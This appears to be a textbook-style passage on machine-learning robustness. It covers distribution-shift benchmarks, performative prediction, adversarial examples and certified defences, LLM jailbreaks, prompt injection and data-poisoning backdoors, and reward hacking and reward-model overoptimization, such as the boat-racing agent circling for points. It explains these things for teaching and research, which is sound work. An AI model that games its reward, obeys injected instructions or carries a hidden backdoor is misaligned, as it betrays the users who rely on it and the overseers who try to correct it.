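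On clean photographs, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9%, which is 45% lower than AlexNet's 43.5%. On corrupted photographs, it was only about 23% lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated how many errors the corruptions added to each network's usual number, and by that measure the later networks were no more robust than AlexNet. This is again the difference between performing well under changed conditions and losing little performance when conditions change. ResNet-50 was the better choice in fog because it made fewer errors there, even though fog added about as many errors to its usual number as to AlexNet's.

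The second benchmark was designed to change almost nothing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs by following the original procedure. They took images from the same website and a similar period, hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform and gave them the original instructions. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%.

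They considered three explanations. Sampling error was too small, since with 10,000 images it should rarely exceed one point. Another was that years of competition had fitted the models to the old test set. In that case the newest models, which had been through the most tuning, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. The ranking of the models also barely changed, and a straight line described the results well:

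new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The remaining explanation was a difference in the images themselves. Recht and colleagues could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest photographs among their candidates. So a small, unintended difference in how people selected images lowered accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had raised it. Researchers later used the straight line as a baseline for effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

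Synthetic fog and a careful reconstruction are both some distance from a real deployment. The WILDS collection brought together ten datasets in which the shift had arisen naturally, across hospitals, countries, cameras, users and years. Five of them give an idea of the range, with ordinary training throughout:

| Task | What changes | Accuracy without the shift | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
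| Finding tumors in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Flagging toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Place and time | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Year and region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing computer code | Code repository | 75.4% | 67.9% |

For the comments, the two figures are the average and the worst group.

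Koh and colleagues point out that such a gap can arise partly because the new data is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded wheat heads are harder to tell apart, so a model trained in Europe might do badly in North America even if its training had included North American fields. A fair comparison tests two models on the same North American images, one trained with some North American data and one without. The wheat and satellite figures come from comparisons of this kind. The tumor figures don't, because the 93.2% was measured on slides from the training hospitals, so some of that gap may exist only because the new hospital's slides were harder.

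WILDS also selected for datasets on which shift reduces accuracy, and left out several on which it had little effect, including one on recognizing objects seen from a car in different places. It can therefore show that natural shifts sometimes greatly reduce accuracy, but not how often they do.

The team also tried three training methods designed for distribution shift, including group DRO. On nearly every dataset, these did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes they did much worse. The exception was the toxic comments dataset, where group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, still 22 points below the original average.

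### Language models and agents

A language model learns from far more varied material than the classifiers in those benchmarks, so it is harder to tell which conditions are new to it. Changed conditions can still greatly worsen its performance, as they did for the chatbots in the *Nature Medicine* study. When people described the medical scenarios in conversation, the wording changed but the right diagnosis for each scenario stayed the same, which is closest to covariate shift. Incomplete descriptions may explain some of the decline, because no model can recover a symptom that a person leaves out.

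GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 45 points between two harnesses, an example of changed tools in a long session. The games were identical, but the harnesses let the model carry forward different amounts of its earlier work.

An agent can also cause part of the shift itself. If it deletes the wrong file in its third step, it starts the fourth in a situation that may never have occurred in training.

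### Predictions that change what they predict

A model that only makes predictions can also shift the distribution of its own data if people act on its predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down another road.

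To describe this, they replace the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that results from using the model with settings θ. In causal terms, this is the distribution after do(θ). The quantity to minimize is then the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E over D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ)

Here z is an input paired with its outcome. The model now appears in both the loss and the distribution, so changing the model to fit the data also changes the data.

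The usual response to shift is to retrain on recent data, and one can follow what happens by putting numbers into an example that Perdomo and colleagues give in general form. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are risky and half are safe. If the bank forecast a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the risky ones would default. Each point by which the forecast for them rises above 50% adds a quarter of a point to their real rate. The bank's first model learns from the early data and forecasts 70%. That pushes the real rate to 75%, so the next model forecasts 75%, and the real rate becomes 76.25%. The steps shrink, and forecast and reality meet at about 76.7%. At that point retraining changes nothing, a condition they call performative stability. (For the safe applicants, everything happens in mirror image, from 30% down to about 23.3%.)

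Retraining settles like this if the loss is suitably curved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the distribution. If either condition fails, each retraining can change the distribution again, and the process may never settle.

A stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk. In the example, the average squared error at the stable point is about 0.179. A model that forecasts 90% for the risky applicants has a lower error, 0.170, even though the real default rate is then only 80%. The bank would reduce its error by driving more of its risky customers into default, because their outcomes would be more uniform and therefore easier to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes this as a difference between learning and steering, and discusses a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its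 predictions.

Sometimes a prediction is meant to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts an illness so that doctors can prevent it. If they succeed, the patient stays healthy and the prediction looks wrong. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy after deployment would count these successes as errors, and retraining the model on those records could teach it that such patients are not at risk.

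A performative effect can be one of the shifts already described. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) classes the self-fulfilling loan forecast as label shift, because the forecast changes the rate of default. When borrowers learn what the bank looks for and polish their applications, they change P(x | y) instead, because a customer who will default now looks different on paper. These borrowers are responding to the model deliberately, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) even counts adversarial attacks as a form of performative prediction.

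### What helps, and where it stops

Broader training data are the most obvious remedy. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, networks trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.725 when tested in Indiana, those trained only on Mount Sinai images had 0.756, and those trained on both had 0.815. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that these differences could be due to chance. Pooling also let the networks use the hospital as a cue for pneumonia, except where the pneumonia rates were balanced, so the way sources are combined matters as well as their number. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large datasets contain systematic biases, because the biases come from the world, where cows do tend to stand on grass.

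If the shift is only a covariate shift, developers can reuse old data by reweighting them. Each training example is weighted in proportion to P′(x) / P(x), the ratio of how common such inputs are in use to how common they were in training. If patients over 70 were 5% of the training data and are 50% of the new population, each of them counts ten times. Developers need only unlabelled inputs from the new setting to do this. But the few training examples from patients over 70 then have a very large influence, and if the training data contained no such patients, there are no examples to reweight.

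Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training examples, such as blurred or rotated photographs. It works well for the alterations the developer thought of. According to earlier work that Hendrycks and Dietterich summarize, training on one type of blur isn't enough to prepare a model for other types, and training on several can slightly reduce performance. Gains on artificial changes sometimes carry over to natural ones. Koh and colleagues note that adding blur helped with photographs that were already blurry. They also cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

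Retraining on data from the new setting is the most direct repair, and it is hard to avoid under concept shift, where the correct answer for the same input changes. Detecting that change requires labelled data from both settings, so *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* leaves this case out. Labels can be slow and expensive to get. A bank may wait up to ten years to learn whether a ten-year loan was sound, and by then conditions may have changed again. Where predictions affect outcomes, retraining also has the weaknesses shown in the loan example.

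A system can also abstain, passing the cases it is likely to get wrong to a person. If the model with 98% and 70% accuracy could recognize every case in the second group and hand it over, it would be 98% accurate on the rest. People would have to handle one case in twenty with the 95/5 mix, but half of all cases with the 50/50 mix. The Thai clinics had a similar but milder problem with rejected photographs. Abstaining turns a loss of accuracy into a loss of coverage, which can be just as serious under a large shift. It also depends on a reliable signal that a case is unusual. A classifier that has learned to identify sheep by the grass around them may be most confident when it mistakes an empty hillside for sheep.

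## Robustness to inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary doesn't pick inputs at random, and so may find failures that random testing would miss. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

The right measure against an adversary is therefore the loss on the worst input the adversary could supply, not the expected risk. An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make a system fail.

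Some researchers study adversarial examples without having an attacker in mind. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a powerful adversary tries and fails to make a system misbehave, chance probably won't make it misbehave either. This holds only for chance changes that the adversary could also have made. They also doubt that making a self-driving car misread a road sign, a popular example of the security threat, is realistic, since real attackers may gain little money from it.

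### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an adversary wants, knows and is allowed to change. It has the same role as the domain in the four-part definition of robustness. Without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an adversary with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, or tamper with the model itself.

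An adversary may be satisfied with any wrong answer or may need a particular one. The maker of a malware detector may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but not about harmless ones that the detector flags.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its adjustable numbers, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in computer security as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may still depend on a secret, as encryption depends on a key, but only if the defender can easily replace the secret after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker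 can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

As for what the adversary may change, researchers who work on images usually allow any alteration up to a certain size:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, d is a distance and ε is the adversary's budget. The ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single color value. A digital image typically stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary move every value by up to 8 steps. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one large change can use as much of the budget as many small ones.

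The limit on the size of the change is meant to keep the correct answer the same. A cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, so if the classifier stops answering "cat", it is wrong. Size is a poor criterion for malware, because the adversary can rewrite as much of the program as necessary provided it still does its damage.

Carlini and colleagues accept that these budgets are a poor match for real threats, but they think a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That is plausible for an attacker who uploads an image file and controls every pixel, but less obvious for one who can only put a sticker on a road sign and has no control over the camera or the light.

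### The worst permitted change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the threat model into a goal for training:

min over θ of E over D of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, δ is a change to the image x, and S is the set of permitted changes, such as all those within 8/255. L is the loss when the model with settings θ receives the altered image x + δ and the correct answer is still y. "Max over δ in S" selects the permitted change that causes the highest loss, which is the attacker's problem. "E over D" averages these highest losses over images from the ordinary distribution D. "Min over θ" selects the settings that minimize this average, which is the defender's problem.

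Group DRO has the same min-max form, but it takes the worst case over groups, whereas here each image has its own worst case.

With the zero-or-one loss, the part in brackets equals 1 if any permitted change leads to a wrong answer. Suppose a classifier gets 94 of 100 test images right, but some permitted change would make it wrong on 30 of those 94. Its clean accuracy, the share of all test images it gets right when they are unchanged, is 94%. Its robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under the worst permitted change, is 64%.

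Robust accuracy is still partly an average, because the adversary chooses the change but not the starting image. If a classifier's robust accuracy is 64%, it can be made to misclassify 36 of every 100 test images, and an attacker who can start from any photograph needs only one such image. A robust accuracy of 64% therefore doesn't mean that 64% of determined attackers will fail.

Robustness to an adversary is also hard to measure. Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so testers search for one that produces an error. The usual search follows the gradient, which gives the direction to move each color value to raise the loss. The image counts as a failure if the search finds such a change, but if it finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured this way can therefore be too high but not too low, apart from sampling error.

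### Why tiny changes can matter

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin with the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and an adversary can change each input by 0.01. The adversary raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, so together they add 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0.

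If the directions are random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical total is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever the score is above zero, and an image scores 0.5. An adversary who chooses the directions to lower the score can easily flip the answer. Random changes would have to add up to about sixteen times their typical total to flip it.

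The effect of chosen changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while the effect of random changes grows only in proportion to √n. With 100,000 inputs, the chosen changes move the score by 100 and the random ones typically by about 0.3. A model can therefore cope well with random noise, such as some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and still be easy to attack.

When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one of their networks for recognizing handwritten digits, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training the network on digits with random noise barely helped: its error rate under attack was 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another. The researchers also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, with alterations no bigger than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

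The arithmetic is exact for a weighted sum but not for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks still behave nearly like weighted sums, because their designers build them from almost linear parts to make training easier. They pointed out in support that a fast attack based on this assumption works on many networks. This near-linearity could also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another.

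*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation directly. Many networks are made up of a very large number of linear pieces, and if the explanation were strictly true, an image and its altered version should lie on the same piece. In its tests, they lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the explanation. But a function can still climb fairly steadily across many pieces, so small changes may still add up in a network even if their simple sum no longer gives the size of the effect.

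Researchers have proposed competing explanations for adversarial examples. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), the earliest was that they lie in rare, isolated pockets of the input space, but later work found that they fill dense regions. Another explanation is that they arise from features of the data that predict the answer well but are easy to disturb.

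### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most direct way to pursue the min-max objective. At each step, the developer attacks the current model to find damaging changes to a batch of images, then trains the model on the altered images with their original labels. The developer has to keep making new attacks because a change that fooled the model earlier in training may no longer work.

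In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, training a network on attacked digits cut its error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still 81.4% confident on average when it got an attacked digit wrong. Their attack made one large step in the direction of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues found that when attacks were allowed to make large changes to the input, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle only the narrow set of changes those attacks produce and had no resistance to attacks that make several smaller steps.

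They therefore trained on the stronger attacks. These are their results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Test images | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 56.1% |
| Seven-step attack | 50.0% |
| Twenty-step attack | 45.8% |
| Seven-step attack computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

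All the rows are for the same network, so testing it with only the one-step attack would have overestimated its robustness by at least ten points. The last row shows how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't have access to the network itself.

Adversarial training with a seven-step attack before each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. It also needs larger networks, because the model has to classify a whole region around each image correctly instead of a single point. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave the same answer to every image, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2% for their large CIFAR-10 network after ordinary training.

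If a model's loss is small for every permitted change to an image, no permitted attack on that image can work. The min-max objective aims for this guarantee, but developers train only on the changes their search finds. To check how much the search might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached similar losses every time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

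That conjecture has held up well for their own model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 network from their work at 44.04% accuracy under a later and stronger set of attacks, less than two percentage points below the figure they reported. This shows that the later attacks found few additional errors, but it doesn't prove that no stronger attack exists. It also applies only to the budget used in training. Their network for handwritten digits kept at least 89.3% accuracy within its training budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it.

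### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted change to a given input can alter the model's answer. Exact checks become impractical for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a method that doesn't require analysing the network.

Their method, randomized smoothing, can use any classifier. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that this answer can't change as long as the adversary's alteration has an ℓ2 length below

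R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. If p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01 instead, R rises to 1.16.

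The proof works because the noise is much larger than the adversary's change, so noisy copies of the original image and of the altered one are largely the same images. If the network gives one answer far more often than any other on copies of the original, it must also give that answer most often on copies of the altered image. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet. An image counts towards certified accuracy if the classifier labels it correctly and the proof covers every change up to the stated length.

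| ℓ2 length of permitted change | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These results date from 2019, and the permitted changes are small. A change with an ℓ2 length of 1.0 can move one pixel by the full 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over all the color values in a 224-by-224 image, moves each value by about a third of a step. The usual ℓ∞ test on ImageNet allows every value to move by 4 steps.

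Certification is also slow. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, while getting an answer without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Because the developer has to estimate p_A from a sample, each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a confidently wrong answer can get one too, just as the classifier that always answered "healthy" met the formula for robustness. The proof covers only changes of limited ℓ2 length, so it doesn't protect against a large rotation of the image, for example. The method also abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary who can't force a wrong answer may still be able to force an abstention, which would disrupt a service that needs answers.

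### The best scores on RobustBench

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In April 2026 its leaderboards included these results, all for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, network from Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best robust accuracy | 93.68% | 73.71% |
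| CIFAR-100, best robust accuracy | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The best CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It misclassifies about 26 images in 100 under attack, including 6 that it gets wrong without one. Robust accuracy on RobustBench is much lower for CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 categories instead of ten.

The model in second place shows how such scores can overstate robustness. Its developers took the leading model and added a component called MeanSparse, which reduces small variations in the network's internal values. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, higher than the leader's. A further attack that took the new component into account reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the leader's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended models with undefended ones, still gives 75.28% and calls this model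 the most robust on CIFAR-10.

### Why defences look stronger than they are

Researchers measure a defence by searching for inputs that defeat it, so a poor search makes the defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be wrong. RobustBench lists two defences from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%, which is hardly better than no defence. A third, from 2021, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adding an attack transferred from another model lowered this to 64.20%.

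A common cause is gradient masking. The defence distorts the gradient, so a search can no longer use it to work out which way to change the color values. The damaging changes still exist, and an attacker who knows about the defence can look for them in other ways, such as observing how the outputs respond to different inputs. Partly for this reason, RobustBench generally excludes defences that behave randomly or run an optimization loop while classifying, which often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Randomized smoothing can also behave randomly, but a proof supports its robustness claims.

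In an adaptive evaluation, attackers who know the defence design their attacks against it. Carlini and colleagues say evaluators should ask what could possibly defeat the defence and show that none of it works. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks to earlier defences. Evaluators should try several different kinds of attack, adjust the settings of each, and work out why any standard attack fails before they credit the defence. They should also stay within the stated threat model. If a defence claims to withstand changes up to a certain ℓ2 length, defeating it with a longer change doesn't refute that claim, although it may show that the defence has little practical use.

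One weakness of adaptive evaluation is that the result depends on the attackers' skill and effort. The developers of a defence know it best, but they also want it to work. Carlini and colleagues ask them to change their mindset completely and try as hard as possible to break it. Asking outsiders to attack it as well seems safer, and RobustBench invites such evaluations alongside its standard attacks.

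Attacks give an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under attack and a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, so the true figure lies between them. This is about as precise as such measurements get, but the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Most of the stronger models on the leaderboard have only the upper bound from attacks.

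### Language models and agents

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in something the model will read while working for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow them as if the user had written them. Prompt injection is especially serious for agents, because they can send files or run programs as well as produce text.

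In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data. The attacker may want the finished model to behave differently on particular inputs, or may want to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An ordinary test won't reveal a backdoor unless the test inputs include the trigger. Language models are exposed to data poisoning because they are trained on data from across the internet, where almost anyone can publish.

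For images, a "small change" is one that keeps the image within a limited distance of the original and leaves the correct answer the same. Neither part of this definition works well for text. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the right response has changed.

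Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a deeper reason in *Position*. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so an attack is interesting only if the altered image still shows the same thing. But developers want a language model never to produce harmful content, whatever the input, so an attack doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt. Researchers therefore usually allow any text. This includes trivial cases, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

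For prompt injection, S in the min-max formula could limit where the adversary can change the input rather than how much. The user's request would stay fixed, and the adversary could write anything in the web page or email but nothing elsewhere. This would make the threat model clear, but S would then contain every possible text for the web page or email, which is far too many to search.

L is also hard to define, because it has to measure how bad an output is and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but Rando and colleagues warn that many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. They also warn that attackers may be able to fool the judge. They consider success hard to define for prompt injection too, though some cases seem easier than they suggest. For example, researchers can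 check a log to see whether an agent sent a file to an address that its user never mentioned.

Searching for the worst input is also harder for language models than for image models. An attacker can change an image by tiny amounts in the direction the gradient gives, but can change text only one piece at a time. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks by hand than automated methods do. An automated search gives a rough idea of the worst case for an image model, but a failed search on a language model is much weaker evidence of robustness. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

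These difficulties affect how to read a resistance rate, the share of attacks that a model withstands. Suppose a developer reports that an agent resisted 99% of injected instructions. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The actual probability could be lower if most attempts are variations on an attack that the agent always resists, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure. A useful report would include how many attempts the attackers had, whether they designed their attacks for that defence, and how well the agent did its ordinary work, since a model could resist all attacks simply by refusing all requests.

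## Errors in the objective a system is given

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect resistance rate, because that score doesn't measure whether the model does the ordinary work users want. Training a model on that score would be a specification error, because the objective would differ from what the developers wanted.

### The wish, the written objective and the behavior

Vika's *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018) announced a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that sorts technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Ortega and Maini distinguish three versions of a system's objective. The ideal specification is what the designers wish for. The design specification is the objective they give the system, and the revealed specification is the one an observer would infer from the system's behavior.

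Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, apply this scheme to a robot that moves a mug. The designers want the robot to put the mug in the right place within a certain time, without breaking anything. They give it a formula that rewards keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes slowness or a wrong location. The formula doesn't include the mug's condition, so the robot could score well even if it cracked the mug by slamming it down in the right spot.

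Rudner and Toner give the real example of a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants' resumes from one to five stars. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the resumes of people it had already hired. The tool learned to favor similar applicants and gave lower ratings to resumes with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.

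In both examples the design specification departs from the ideal one, which Ortega and Maini class as a specification problem. A gap between the design specification and the revealed one is harder to classify. They also count some of these gaps as specification problems, such as when a system finds a way to tamper with its own reward. A later refinement of their scheme divides these cases by adding another level, the program that actually runs. A bug in the program that lets the system overwrite its reward is still a specification problem, but if the program is correct and the system behaves badly anyway, it has a robustness problem. An example is a robot that breaks things while trying out actions, even though its reward correctly penalizes breakage. Goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, can also occur under a correct specification,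 as DeepMind (2022) points out.

### Reward hacking

The classic example of reward hacking comes from a boat-racing video game. Developers trained a system to earn points, expecting it to race. It earned more by circling in a harbor and hitting the same targets repeatedly, colliding with other boats and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. The system was highly skilled at the task its reward described. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming and compare it to a student getting homework answers right by copying them.

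Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the true objective, and J₂(π) the total it can expect under the written one, which they call the proxy. The two objectives are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In the boat race, circling in the harbor (π) scores higher on the written objective than finishing the race (π′), but the designers prefer π′. If no two policies under consideration are ranked in opposite orders like this, the objectives are unhackable, and improving the written score can never make the true result worse.

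Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The rewards for the rooms appear in that order:

| True rewards | Written rewards | Hackable? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone outscores bedroom plus kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic plus bedroom outscores kitchen alone |

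Leaving out the kitchen is harmless in the first row, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. Leaving out the bedroom too causes trouble, because the two together are worth more than the attic.

Even the first row is safe only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, one policy might clean only the attic, one day in ten, and another only the kitchen, every day. The written rewards give the first policy 0.1 and the second 0, while the true rewards give them 0.1 and 1, so the written objective ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, among all policies that may act at random, two objectives are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. If there are only finitely many policies, a written objective can usually differ from the true one and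 still be unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms this and corrects a condition in the original theorem.

The definition is very strict. An objective is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny and training would never lead from the better policy to the worse one. Nearly every real objective is therefore hackable, so knowing that an objective is hackable does little to help a developer predict whether a particular training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

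*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking, which starts from a base policy such as typical human driving. The written objective must correlate with the true one under that policy, and reward hacking occurs if training on the written objective produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict. The definition misses cases where a system exploits a loophole but still does better than the base policy.

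### How much optimization is too much

Developers of language models often can't write down what makes a reply good, so they train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and then scores new ones. Its scores become the reward for training the language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer optimizes a language model too hard for those scores.

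Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge enough replies would have been expensive. They labeled 100,000 pairs of replies with the gold model, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimized a language model against the smaller ones. They did this with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. They could then check every result against the gold score.

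To measure how far optimization had moved the language model, they used the distance

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E over π of log[π(reply) / π₀(reply)]

Here π₀ is the model before optimization and π is the model after it. The ratio is the probability that π gives a particular reply divided by the probability that π₀ does. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of that ratio over the replies π gives. If optimization changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and d is zero. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL of about 5.9 and a d, its square root, of about 2.4.

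With best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. R is the improvement over the starting model, a is how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b is how quickly that gain wears off. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | True reward R(d) |
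|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. By d = 10 the model is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse, even though the score it was optimized for keeps rising. Halving b to 0.05 moves the peak to d = 10 and raises the maximum true reward to 5.

The values of a and b are illustrative. Best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion replies to reach a d of 5. The largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. That experiment was still a good test of the curve, because Gao and colleagues had chosen the curve's form after seeing results only up to n = 1,000.

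Random error in the reward model can't explain why the curve turns down. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise varies as much as the true score. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average, so selecting for high scores still improves replies. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to replies unlike those the reward model learned from, a distribution shift that optimization itself causes. For example, if longer replies were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

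Larger reward models had a smaller b. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Penalizing movement away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model in each of k rounds adds b·d·log k to the reinforcement learning curve. With b = 0.1 and d = 5, four rounds add about 0.7.

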